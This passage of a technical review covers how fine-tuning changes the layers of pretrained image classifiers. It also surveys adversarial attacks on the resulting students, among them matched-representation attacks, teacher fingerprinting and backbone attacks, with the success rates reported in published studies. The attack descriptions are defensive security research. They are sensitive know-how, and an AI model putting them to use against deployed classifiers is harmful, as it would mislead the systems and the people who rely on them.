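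Penalties of this kind don't suit every task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L²-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on tasks very different from ImageNet. Using L²-SP only for the lower layers and weight decay for the upper ones was usually best, which would still keep the early layers close to the teacher's. Lee and colleagues tested a related penalty on the absolute change in each weight. Compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 79.9% to 81.7% but lowered it on corrupted ImageNet images from 50.7% to 48.8%.

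### Training the new last layer first

*Learn Faster and Forget Slower via Fast and Stable Task Adaptation* (2020) explains that the copied layers at first receive the student's errors multiplied by the new last layer's random weights, which can slow or damage training. Many developers therefore freeze the copied layers until the last layer has learned the task, then fine-tune all the layers.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) measured how far fine-tuning moved the representation just before the last layer in ResNet-50 students that classified animals. Ordinary fine-tuning moved it by an average of 0.0188. Training the last layer first reduced this to 0.0011, about 17 times less. The paper's theory of feature distortion predicts a reduction, but this measurement doesn't show how much the early layers changed.

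Juodelyte and colleagues did compare early layers, and found that training the last layer first produced essentially the same pattern of similarity as ordinary fine-tuning, with more variation between repeated runs. Their learning rate was already very low, so there may have been little change to prevent.

The table rates the evidence for each condition's effect on early layers specifically:

| Condition | Effect on early layers | Strength of evidence |
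|---|---|---|
| New task instead of the teacher's own | More change | Moderate: a direct comparison, but in one small network |
| Random labels | Much more change | Moderate: the same small network, on two image collections |
| Pretraining on ImageNet instead of radiology images | Less change | Moderate: seven tasks, but one teacher of each kind |
| Corrupted images | Probably more change | Weak to moderate: mostly accuracy, not movement |
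| Higher learning rate | More change | Moderate: follows from the update rule, but few measurements isolate early layers |
| More training steps | Usually more change | Moderate: seen in several convolutional networks |
| Lower learning rate for early layers only | Less change | Fairly strong: follows from the update rule and agrees with tests on ResNet-50 |
| SGD with an AdamW-pretrained teacher | Probably more change | Weak to moderate: gradients at the first step and results of freezing |
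| Penalty for leaving the teacher's weights | Less change | Fairly strong: measured neuron by neuron, but on one task |
| Training the last layer first | Unclear | Weak: a large effect near the output, little visible effect on early layers |
| Larger network | Less change | Moderate: several networks, all on medical images |

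## What does theory say about which layers move and when an input carries over?

Experiments mostly found that early layers end up closest to the teacher. The best-known exact results about how layers move don't explain this, because they apply to simplified networks in which the size of a layer's weights matters more than its depth.

### Every layer's squared norm changes by the same amount

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one layer of weights after another, with nothing in between:

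f(x) = W_N ⋯ W_2 W_1 x.

Suppose training follows gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each layer then changes at the rate

dW_h/dt = −∂L/∂W_h,

where L is the error. Let ‖W_h‖² be the sum of the squares of all the weights in layer h. By the chain rule,

d‖W_h‖²/dt = −2 ⟨W_h, ∂L/∂W_h⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This sum measures how L responds when all the weights in layer h grow by the same small percentage. But multiplying any one layer by c multiplies the output by c, whichever layer it is, so L responds in the same way. The right side is therefore equal for all layers. Their squared norms rise or fall together by the same amount, and the difference between any two of them stays constant.

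Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this norm-balance law for networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the same reasoning works. The law also holds between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and for convolutional layers if each filter weight is counted once.

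### Two weights are enough to show that depth doesn't protect

Take the network f(x) = w₂w₁x, with an early weight w₁ = 2 and a late weight w₂ = 0.5. Their product is 1, and the new task requires a product of 2. The law keeps w₁² − w₂² at 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. Together with w₁w₂ = 2, this gives

w₁ ≈ 2.15 and w₂ ≈ 0.93.

Both squares have risen by about 0.62, but the early weight has moved by only 0.15 and the late one by 0.43. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the larger weight moves more slowly. With the starting values swapped, the early weight moves more:

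| Training | Early weight | Late weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2 → 2.15 | 0.5 → 0.93 |
| Gradient flow, starting values swapped | 0.5 → 0.93 | 2 → 2.15 |
| Gradient flow, equal starting values | 1 → 1.41 | 1 → 1.41 |
| Simplified Adam | 2 → 2.35 | 0.5 → 0.85 |

Depth alone therefore does not protect early layers. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved a slightly larger version of this model exactly, with several early weights and a separate learning rate for each layer. They call a start "upstream" if it makes earlier layers learn faster and "downstream" if it makes later ones learn faster. In their experiments, upstream starts made the early layers of convolutional networks easier to interpret, but those networks started from random weights, not from a teacher.

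A teacher's balance between layers depends partly on how its developers initialized it. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyzed networks that resemble many two-weight networks side by side. They pretrained these networks, replaced their last layers and fine-tuned them. Networks whose early layers started pretraining with smaller weights could reuse the features they had learned and also refine them. The same initialization choices affected how well ResNets performed on new images after fine-tuning. The theory predicts accuracy on new data, not how far each layer moves.

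### Where the law stops

Equal changes in squared norm don't mean equal distances. If a layer's squared norm rises by s, the layer must move by at least

√(‖W‖² + s) − ‖W‖.

For s = 9, this is 0.44 for a layer with norm 10 and 0.11 for a layer with norm 40. Either layer may move much farther by changing direction. For example, a filter that changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) moves by 1.41, but its norm stays at 1.

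The law also restricts training very little. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré proved in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) that two convolutions with a ReLU between them have exactly one conserved quantity per intermediate feature map. With 64 feature maps throughout and 3 by 3 filters, that makes 64 conserved quantities for 73,728 weights.

In a ResNet, the law applies inside each block but not from one block to the next, so it can't be used to compare the first block with the last. A block outputs x + Uσ(Vx), where V and U are convolutions and σ is ReLU. Doubling V and halving U leaves the output unchanged. But doubling U doubles only part of what the next block receives, because x also arrives through the shortcut. No rescaling of the next layer can undo that. For filters as large as the image, Marcotte and colleagues proved that no conserved quantity links the two layers on either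 side of such a connection.

Batch normalization changes the law. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) showed in *Neural Mechanics* that because rescaling a normalized filter doesn't affect the error, gradient flow keeps the filter's norm fixed and can only change its direction. There is then no fixed relation between how far filters turn in different layers.

With finite steps, each update slightly lengthens a normalized filter, while weight decay shortens it. In the simplest model in *Neural Mechanics*, the two effects eventually balance, and each filter then turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, this is about a quarter of a degree, whether the filter is in the first layer or the last. However, reaching this balance takes on the order of 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 50,000 in this example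 and more at the low learning rates common in fine-tuning. Noise from random batches also affects the speed.

Without batch normalization, weight decay multiplies the difference between two layers' squared norms by e^(−2ληn) after n steps. With the same settings, 10,000 steps would reduce the difference of 3.75 to about 3.07. Because training steps have finite size, the full formula also includes a term that depends on the gradients. The full formula closely matched measurements on VGG-16.

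The law is a better guide at low learning rates. Marcotte and colleagues showed that over n steps of gradient descent without weight decay, the difference in squared norms drifts on average by at most Cη²n, where η is the learning rate and C is a limit on the average squared gradient. For 10,000 steps, this limit is 0.01C at a learning rate of 0.001 but 100C at 0.1. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) derives a formula for the drift in ReLU networks, but it applies only while the steps are small enough to avoid persistent oscillation.

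Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied larger steps in the two-weight network. Once training oscillates, the weights move toward balance. A solution is stable only if η(w₁² + w₂²) ≤ 2, so the endpoint 2.15 and 0.93 is unstable at learning rates above about 0.36. At 0.4, the difference between the squared weights has to fall from 3.75 to 3 or less. At exactly 3, the weights are 2 and 1, so the early weight ends where it started and the late one has doubled.

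Adam follows a different rule, which Marcotte and colleagues simplified so that every weight moves at the same speed, in whichever direction reduces the error. In two-layer linear networks, they found a conserved quantity only in the two-weight case, where |w₁| − |w₂| stays constant. Under this simplified rule, both weights in the table move by 0.35, regardless of their size.

### When all layers barely move

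In lazy training, a network learns its task while its weights hardly change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, attribute this to the scale of the network's output. If the output is multiplied by α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in it. For a smooth network trained by gradient flow, they proved that if the output starts at zero, the weights stay within a distance proportional to 1/α of their starting values over any fixed training time. The network then behaves almost like its linear approximation around those values.

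Wide networks can have this scaling built in. Suppose the output is the sum of m neurons' contributions divided by √m. If each neuron's weights move by about 1/√m in a useful direction, the output changes by about

m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1.

With 10,000 neurons, each needs to move only about 0.01. Networks with standard random weights become lazy as their layers get infinitely wide. Chizat and colleagues stress that width alone doesn't make a network lazy, because dividing the output by the number of neurons, m, instead of √m keeps the neurons moving however many there are.

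For squared error, they give a sufficient condition for lazy training:

‖h(w₀) − y*‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

Here h(w₀) is the initial output, y* is the desired output, Dh is the sensitivity of the output to the weights, and D²h is how quickly that sensitivity changes. In the two-weight network, the left side is |w₁w₂ − 2|/(w₁² + w₂²). It is 0.24 for starting weights of 2 and 0.5, but 0.01 for 10 and 0.1. Training moves the second pair to about 10.002 and 0.2. The first factor is the initial error, so a student should be closer to lazy training if its starting weights nearly solve the new task.

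Ordinary convolutional networks seem to be far from lazy when they train from scratch. When Chizat and colleagues forced a widened VGG-11 into lazy training on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 89.7% normally. A widened ResNet reached 56.7% instead of 91.0%. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence on output scale in networks of finite width, where a smaller output promotes feature learning and a larger one makes training lazier. Fine-tuning could still be lazy, because a student starts from trained weights. But lazy training doesn't guarantee that an input carries over, because the many tiny changes that can add up to a new output for an ordinary image could also add up to a mismatch between two inputs.

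### How a random last layer distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* analyzes a student with a layer of features B and a new last layer v, so that f(x) = vᵀBx. As with the three-weight filter earlier, each update to B is a combination of the training inputs, so if an input u is perpendicular to all of them, Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs similar to the training data but not those of other inputs, which the paper calls distortion. Because v adapts to the changed features, it fits the unchanged ones badly.

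A random last layer makes this worse because it must change a lot, and a version of the norm-balance law links its change to B's. Suppose the early weight in the two-weight network is 2, the new last weight is 0 and the task again requires a product of 2. Gradient flow moves the early weight to 2.20 and the last weight to 0.91. If the developer trains the last weight first, it reaches 1 and the error falls to zero, so the early weight stays at 2. When the teacher has perfect features, the paper proves that training the student's last layer first avoids errors on unfamiliar inputs, whereas starting with a random last layer causes some error throughout fine-tuning.

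These proofs assume a two-layer linear network, squared error, gradient flow, and training inputs that leave some directions of the input space uncovered. The main result is informative only if the teacher's features are already close to ideal. Experiments with deep networks partly agree with the theory. On ten collections of unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, training only the last layer 66.2%, and doing the two in turn 68.9%. In the animal classifiers described earlier, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of images by 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction.

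The theory treats everything below the last layer as one layer, so it doesn't predict whether early layers change more than late ones. A first convolution probably has no weight directions that the training inputs leave uncovered. Each of ResNet-50's first filters has 147 weights, and a single standard photograph provides 12,544 patches to train them on. Updates may still be small in directions where patches vary little, but they are not guaranteed to be zero.

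### A condition for carry-over

The following condition is this reference's own derivation. Let x′ be a matched input and x_t its target, and let e be the error of the match in the teacher:

e = ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖.

Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of the two representations by at most d. As before, write Δ(x) = S_K(x) − T_K(x) for the shift. Then

S_K(x′) − S_K(x_t) = [T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)] + Δ(x′) − Δ(x_t).

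The three parts have norms of at most e, d and d, so

‖S_K(x′) − S_K(x_t)‖ ≤ e + 2d.

Now let r be the distance from S_K(x_t) to the student's decision boundary, meaning the nearest layer-K representation to which the student's later layers would give another label. If

e + 2d < r,

the student must give x′ the same label as the target. For frozen layers d = 0, and the condition becomes e < r.

The attacker can calculate e from the teacher, but d and r depend on the hidden student. Failing the condition doesn't mean that the attack fails, because x′ may have moved in a harmless direction. The term 2d also assumes the worst case, in which the two representations move in opposite directions. Any shift they have in common cancels, so a less demanding condition is enough:

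e + ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x_t)‖ < r.

The difference can be large. For example, the teacher's filter [1, 0, −1] gives 0 for both the flat patch (2, 2, 2) and the spiked patch (2, 3, 2). If fine-tuning adds 0.2 to each weight, the student's filter [1.2, 0.2, −0.8] gives 1.2 for the flat patch and 1.4 for the spiked one. Here e = 0 and d = 1.4, so the bound on the error is 2.8, but the actual error is 0.2. If the student's label changes when the response reaches 2, then r = 0.8. The first condition fails because 2.8 is greater than 0.8, but the input still carries over because the actual error is less than 0.8.

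The gap between the bound and the actual error is even wider for a shared rotation, which leaves a match intact. If a representation of length 10 lies in the plane of rotation, a 90-degree rotation moves it by 14.1. The bound counts this shift twice, giving e + 28.3, but the actual error is still e.

### How weight changes limit the shift

For a chain of ReLU layers without batch normalization, weight changes limit d. Let s_k be the most that layer k's weights can stretch any input in the teacher, and ε_k the most that the change in those weights can stretch one. Since ReLU never increases the distance between two representations, the shift d_k after layer k satisfies

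d_k ≤ (s_k + ε_k) d_{k−1} + ε_k ‖T_{k−1}(x)‖, with d_0 = 0.

The first term is the shift from earlier layers, possibly magnified. The second comes from the change in layer k itself.

Suppose that s_k + ε_k = 2 and ε_k = 0.02 in every layer, and that the input and all the teacher's representations have norm 100. The limit on the shift is

- 0.02 × 100 = 2 after one layer,
- 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 after two layers,
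- 2 × 6 + 2 = 14 after three layers, and
- 2,046 after ten layers.

If e = 0.5 and r = 5 at each layer, the condition guarantees carry-over through the first layer, where e + 2d is at most 4.5, but not through the second, where it could be as high as 12.5. After ten layers the bound is useless. The bound assumes that every layer magnifies the earlier shift as much as it can, which is unlikely in a real network.

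The first layer allows a tighter bound. Its response before ReLU is linear, so whatever the altered image and its target have in common cancels, and the difference between the two shifts is at most ε₁‖x′ − x_t‖. If the two images are 60 apart, this bound is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, whereas 2d is 4.

In a fully connected layer, ε is at most the weight distance. In a convolution, each pixel belongs to several patches, so ε is at most the weight distance times the square root of the largest number of patches that share a pixel. ResNet-50's first convolution has 7 by 7 filters that move two pixels at a time, so a pixel belongs to at most 16 patches and the factor is 4. In the earlier example with a weight distance of 0.097, ε₁ is at most about 0.39. Networks with batch normalization need another term for changes in the normalization, and the normalization can also magnify a shift.

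### The related bound on robustness

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a similar condition for a different question: when does a small alteration δ leave a student's label unchanged? Their student has a frozen representation g and one linear last layer with weights W. If it gives x the label y, it gives x + δ the same label whenever

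‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of |f(x)_y − f(x)_j| / ‖W_y − W_j‖,

where f(x)_j is the student's score for label j and W_j the row of weights that produces it. For a linear last layer, the right side is exactly r. For example, let g(x) = (3, 1), W_y = (1, 0) and W_j = (0, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, and r = 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. The nearest point on the boundary is (2, 2).

The proof uses only the distance between the two representations, so it also applies to a matched input and its target, however different they look. An inequality that guarantees protection against small alterations therefore also guarantees that a sufficiently close match carries over. If e = 1 and the copied layers are frozen, the matched input in the example must carry over. If fine-tuning shifts each representation by up to d = 0.2 and r stays the same, e + 2d is 1.4 and the guarantee just holds. With d = 0.3, e + 2d is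 1.6 and the guarantee no longer holds.

A second theorem by Nern and colleagues limits how much an attack can increase a student's average error. Apart from a sampling term, the limit is proportional to the representation's sensitivity, defined as the average of the largest change that a permitted alteration can make to it. They tested both results with teachers trained to resist attacks:

| Teacher's images | Student's task | Met the condition (frozen) | Correct under attack (frozen) | Correct under attack (full fine-tuning) | Sensitivity, frozen → fine-tuned |
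|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 42.2% | 3.9% | 0.98 → 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clothing | 10.1% | 56.2% | 40% | 2.11 → 6.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 26.3% | 56.8% | 7.5% | 1.05 → 6.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 16% | 38.4% | 15.7 → 12.6 |
| ImageNet | Clothing | 0% | 0% | 63.5% | 53.2 → 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Scenes | 56.2% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 2.7 → 3.8 |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, as did many that didn't. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the student with the CIFAR-100 teacher withstood attacks on about three times as many images as the condition guaranteed. The condition for matched inputs is probably pessimistic for the same reason, even before fine-tuning adds the term 2d.

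Full fine-tuning raised the sensitivity three- to ninefold in students of the CIFAR-100 teacher but lowered it in two of the three students of the ImageNet teacher. Nern and colleagues found that the teacher's sensitivity did not predict how well a fully fine-tuned student would withstand attacks.

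## Do inputs matched inside the teacher stay matched inside the student?

A matched input can fail in a student because the match was too loose in the teacher or because fine-tuning moved the altered image and its target apart. In 2018, Wang and colleagues found examples of both when they attacked four students that had kept different amounts of their teachers.

### Four students

To build a matched input x′ from a source image x and a target x_t, Wang and colleagues minimized

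‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖ + λ · max(d(x′, x) − P, 0)².

The second term is zero while the visible alteration d stays within the limit P, and it grows quickly once d exceeds P. A large λ enforces the limit. Each search took 2,000 steps, or about two minutes on one graphics card.

They measured d with DSSIM, a score designed to agree with human judgments of image quality. Its basic form is (1 − SSIM)/2, where

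SSIM = [(2μ_xμ_y + C₁)/(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)] × [(2σ_xσ_y + C₂)/(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)] × [(σ_xy + C₃)/(σ_xσ_y + C₃)].

The three factors compare the brightness, contrast and structure of two images x and y. μ is an image's mean brightness, σ is the standard deviation of its brightness, σ_xy is the covariance of the two images, and the C's are small constants. If an alteration only raises the mean brightness from 100 to 110, the first factor is about 22,000/22,100 and DSSIM is about 0.002. Wang and colleagues used a version that repeats the comparison at several resolutions. When they limited ordinary pixel distance instead, the alterations were easier to see and often looked like tattoos on the faces.

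They attacked each student with 1,000 random pairs of source and target images. A targeted attack succeeded if the student gave the altered image the target's label. For untargeted attacks, they tried five targets per source, kept the closest match and counted any wrong label as a success.

| Student's task | Training | Frozen layers | Limit P | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
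| 65 faces | 5,850 images, 200 passes | 15 of 16 | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 irises | 16,000 images, 100 passes | 15 of 16 | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | 39,209 images, 50 passes | 10 of 16 | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 flowers | 6,149 images, 150 passes | None | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

(The paper also gives the traffic-sign limit as 0.005 in one place.)

An earlier poster by the same group, *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, had already reported the face result and left full fine-tuning as an open question. The flower student's targeted success rate of 1.1% seemed to settle that question, since random guessing among 102 labels would give about the same rate. Wang and colleagues concluded that the attack is highly effective when only the last layer is new and ineffective after full fine-tuning.

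The four students also differ in task, teacher and limit, so the table alone does not prove this. Another student, which Wang and colleagues trained on the same 102 flowers, makes the conclusion more convincing. Its teacher was VGG16, and they updated only the last layer. With the same limit of 0.003, they fooled it 99.4% of the time. Flowers are therefore not unusually hard to imitate, although the change of teacher from ResNet50 to VGG16 may account for some of the difference.

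The untargeted rates are harder to interpret, because an alteration can cause errors just by acting as noise. The iris student was so sensitive to noise that randomly deleting 2% of an image's pixels reduced its accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%. Untargeted attacks on it succeeded nearly 100% of the time whichever layer they matched. For the flower student, Wang and colleagues reported no comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of the 37.25% may be due to noise rather than to the match inside the teacher.

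### Early layers survive but are hard to match

More than half of the targeted attacks in the traffic-sign task failed, and fine-tuning cannot be the cause. Wang and colleagues matched the images at layer 10, the last frozen layer, where teacher and student are identical. The shift d in the carry-over condition, e + 2d < r, was therefore zero, so the error e of the match must have been too large.

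The same problem was clearer when they repeated the attack at every layer of the teacher. In the face student, matches at layer 13 and above succeeded at least 88.4% of the time. At layer 10 and below, the rate dropped to 1.2%, no better than guessing among 65 faces. In the iris student, it dropped below 40%. All these layers were frozen.

Wang and colleagues explain that early layers represent lines and edges, which are hard to imitate with a small alteration. Exact matches also never become rarer with depth. If two images have the same representation at layer 10, layer 11 receives the same numbers for both and gives the same output. A layer can also turn different inputs into the same output, as ReLU does when it turns both −1 and −5 into 0. Approximate matches can be lost, since a later layer can magnify the error, but the success rates still broadly rose with depth up to the last frozen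 layer.

In the traffic-sign student, success peaked at layer 10. It was lower at earlier layers, which were harder to match, and at later layers, which training had changed. In the flower student, success was low at every layer.

Unchanged early layers are therefore not enough for this kind of attack. If a student has changed only its upper layers, its first convolution may be an exact copy of the teacher's and still be of little use to the attacker.

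### The fully fine-tuned student that was still vulnerable

Full fine-tuning does not always prevent carry-over. Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial that turns a ResNet18 teacher into a student for telling ants from bees. They trained one version with all the copied layers frozen and another with full fine-tuning. With a limit of only 0.001, targeted attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time on the frozen version and 87.4% on the fine-tuned one.

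Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed the ants-and-bees student's weights very little, because it lasted only 25 passes at a learning rate of 0.001. The flower student trained for 150 passes at 0.01. Multiplying passes by learning rate gives a rough comparison: 0.025 for the ants and bees and 1.5 for the flowers, a 60-fold difference. This ignores the number of updates in each pass and the size of the gradients. They did not report how far either student's weights moved, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

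Having only two classes probably also raised the success rate. Any altered ant that the student misclassifies is labeled a bee, so every error counts as a targeted success. It is therefore fairer to compare this result with the flower student's untargeted rate of 37.25% than with its targeted rate of 1.1%. Two classes also have only one boundary between them, so a representation may be able to drift much farther without crossing it. Neither point explains why the frozen and fine-tuned versions did equally well, and their similar results are the best evidence that this particular fine-tuning left the matches almost intact.

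In 2018, many developers would have frozen their teachers' layers anyway. Google's tutorial froze them by default, and Wang and colleagues fooled the resulting student 96.5% of the time. PyTorch's tutorial indicated that freezing gave higher accuracy, but Microsoft's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning. Developers with little data had less choice about freezing. With 50 training images per face instead of 90, a student with only 13 frozen layers reached 19.1% accuracy, compared with 97.69% for one with all but the last layer frozen.

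### Attacks without a target image

Matching requires a picture of the target, but an attacker without one could try to make the teacher misclassify images and hope that the student does too. Wang and colleagues tested this with a standard white-box attack on the teacher, and fewer than 0.3% of the altered images caused errors in any of the four students. They attribute the attack's failure to the student's new last layer, which divides the representations differently.

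Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, had more success with the teacher's labels. They made a student by freezing an ImageNet teacher and training a new last layer on CIFAR-10. They altered each image to move the teacher toward a label it had ranked lower. The student's error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%, but random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so noise alone could account for about half of the increase. The attack worked better when the teacher already assigned the target label a high probability.

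The strength of the alterations may explain the different results. Wang and colleagues used a white-box attack that looks for the smallest alteration that changes the teacher's label. Abdelkader and colleagues kept altering the image for a fixed number of steps, by up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Suppose an image's representation is (3, 1), and the teacher changes its label when the second number exceeds 2. The smallest successful alteration moves the representation to about (3, 2.01). If the student changes its label only when the second number exceeds the first, this alteration doesn't change the student's label, but a stronger one that moves the representation to (3, 3.1) does. The students also differed, and Abdelkader and colleagues' student misclassified more than a fifth of the unaltered images.

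In *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) built images that drive one neuron in the second-to-last layer to a very large value, such as 1,000, while keeping the others at or below zero. They did this without a target image or the teacher's labels. The student's last layer multiplies the large value by a different weight for each class, so the class with the largest weight gets the highest score. If two classes have weights of 0.02 and 0.01, their scores are 20 and 10, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the first class more than 99.99%. With a more ordinary value of 50, the scores would be 1 and 0.5, and the first class would get only 62%.

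Rezaei and Liu tested the attack on face-recognition students with a frozen VGG-Face teacher. With five people to recognize, 91.68% of the built images received some label with at least 95% confidence, compared with 87.17% with 20 people. At 99% confidence, the rate for five people was 87.82%, compared with 12.60% for photographs of strangers. The attacker cannot choose the label in advance but can try images built for different neurons. Producing all five labels took 48 attempts on average, and producing all 20 took 413.

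Rezaei and Liu report that the attack became weaker when the developer retrained more layers, but still worked. A very large response may survive fine-tuning better than a close match does. If fine-tuning reduces a response from 1,000 to 900, it is still far larger than the others, whereas the same shift of 100 could ruin a match. However, the method does not limit how strange the image may look, and the responses are easy to detect, since the largest that Rezaei and Liu saw for normal faces was 47. Attack images with responses limited to 50 almost never worked.

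### Inputs that identify the teacher

All these attacks require the attacker to know the teacher, which a developer may keep secret. Built inputs can help to identify it. For each candidate teacher, Wang and colleagues made images whose representation just before the last layer is as close as possible to zero. When the last layer is the only new one, the student's scores are

S(x) = W_N T_{N−1}(x) + B_N,

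where W_N and B_N are the new layer's weights and biases. If the image was built on the right teacher, the first term nearly vanishes and only the biases remain. In the seven students tested, the biases were almost equal for all classes, so the right image produced unusually even scores.

The Gini coefficient measures how evenly the scores are spread across classes. It is 0 when all the scores are equal and close to 1 when one class has nearly everything. The coefficient averaged at most 0.058 for images built on the right teacher and at least 0.443 for those built on a wrong one. The method could even distinguish two releases of the same network, Google's InceptionV3.

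It failed on the traffic-sign and flower students, where the coefficient was always above 0.839. The traffic-sign student still had ten of its teacher's layers, but the zeros were supposed to appear at layer 15, which training had changed.

In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) used matched pairs instead. They took a photograph, then altered a uniform gray image until it had nearly the same representation as the photograph in a candidate teacher. They sent both images to the student and checked whether it gave them the same label. They repeated this with 100 pairs per candidate and chose the teacher whose pairs most often received the same label. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they needed only the student's top label, not its scores.

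With frozen teachers, the method identified the right teacher for all 126 students, which came from seven teachers and covered six tasks, from handwritten digits to facial attributes. Ten pairs per candidate teacher were enough for 95% of the students, and 50 were enough for all of them. The method correctly gave no answer for 13 of 18 students whose real teacher was not among the candidates, and for 31 of 36 networks trained from scratch.

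Two images can also receive the same label by chance, especially if there are few labels. When Chen and colleagues tested pairs built on VGG19 on students of VGG16, the two labels agreed for 66% to 86% of pairs in cats-and-dogs students, but for only 4% to 13% in students with 100 classes. A high rate of agreement in a two-class student is therefore weak evidence that the images are still matched inside the student.

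Early layers were less useful here as well. Chen and colleagues made students from teachers without their last block of layers and still identified all 126. Without the last two blocks, they identified only 83, although all the remaining layers were frozen. Matching at earlier blocks produced images that looked more like the original photograph, so students of other teachers often gave both images the same label too. Wang and colleagues could not match early layers because they limited how much they altered the image. Chen and colleagues had no such limit, but their early matches were less useful for identifying the student's teacher.

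### What fine-tuning did to the matched pairs

Chen and colleagues also retrained the last one to five blocks of each teacher. For AlexNet and ResNet18, five blocks include all the copied convolutional layers. Identification generally became less accurate as more blocks were retrained, but it did not fail at once. The correct teacher's lead over the other candidates shrank most in ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. Retraining the upper blocks of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 had less effect.

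The three more affected networks have batch normalization between their convolutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that updates to its running averages changed the representations substantially. This fits the tests in which new normalization statistics alone changed a student's accuracy. But the networks also differ in other ways, so separating the causes would require an experiment that froze only the averages.

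Chen and colleagues also changed the learning rate, which complicates the comparison. They used 0.001 when retraining up to three blocks but 0.00001 for four or five, because training was unstable at the higher rate. Some students with more retrained blocks may therefore have stayed closer to their teachers, and identification may even have improved. As with the ants-and-bees student, the number of trainable layers is a poor guide to how well inputs matched in the teacher stay matched in the student.

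Pairs should in principle withstand fine-tuning better than zero images, because any shift that both images share cancels out. A zero image has no second image to cancel its shift, so any movement away from zero affects the student's scores. The two methods have been compared only on frozen teachers, where pairs did about as well as zero images once Chen and colleagues used more than ten pairs per candidate.

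Later work identified teachers without needing the candidates' weights. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) built matched images by querying each candidate and estimating which pixel changes would improve the match. They estimated that this cost at most $100 per candidate. They identified the hidden teacher in most of the services they tested and never named a wrong one. The teachers in their image-classification tests were frozen, so the results do not show whether such matches persist after fine-tuning.

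### Newer tests on fine-tuned students

The largest recent study found much more carry-over than the flower student would suggest. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 students from 21 families of public teachers, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. Their "backbone attack" uses only the teacher. It alters an image x step by step to increase

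1 − cos(T(x′), T(x)),

where T is the teacher's final representation and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two representations. The attack was more effective than a strong method that queries the student many times, and it came close to attacks with full access to the student's weights. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this study, it worked well however the developer had tuned the student.

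This is consistent with the flower result because the backbone attack has an easier goal. It only has to push an image's representation away from the original, in any direction, while a matched input has to reach a particular point. Suppose the attack moves the representation by m in the teacher, and fine-tuning shifts the original and altered representations by at most d each. In the student, they are still at least m − 2d apart. With m = 10 and d = 1, at least 80% of the distance remains. The same shifts could move a perfectly matched pair 2 apart, which may be enough to give the two images different labels. Any wrong label also counts as a success for the backbone attack, including mistakes the student already made on the unaltered image.

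Arakelyan and colleagues also let the attacker fine-tune a sibling of the hidden student and build inputs on that. The backbone attack, which builds inputs on the teacher, was generally more effective than using a sibling made with limited knowledge of the hidden student, even though siblings can change in similar ways. The comparison is not quite even, because the sibling attacks targeted labels and the backbone attack targeted representations.

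A closer successor to the 2018 experiment is *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, in which Lei and colleagues trained a network to match any image to one chosen target. The teachers were ResNet18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with different methods. In one test, students fine-tuned the whole encoder on STL-10, another collection of everyday objects. The table shows how often these students gave the altered images the target's label, averaged over three collections that the attacker might use to train the altering network, along with the same average for frozen encoders:

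| Teacher's pretraining method | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100% | 99.99% |
| SimCLR | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| NNCLR | 99.93% | 99.23% |
| ReSSL | 99.64% | 84.26% |
| SwAV | 100% | 99.85% |
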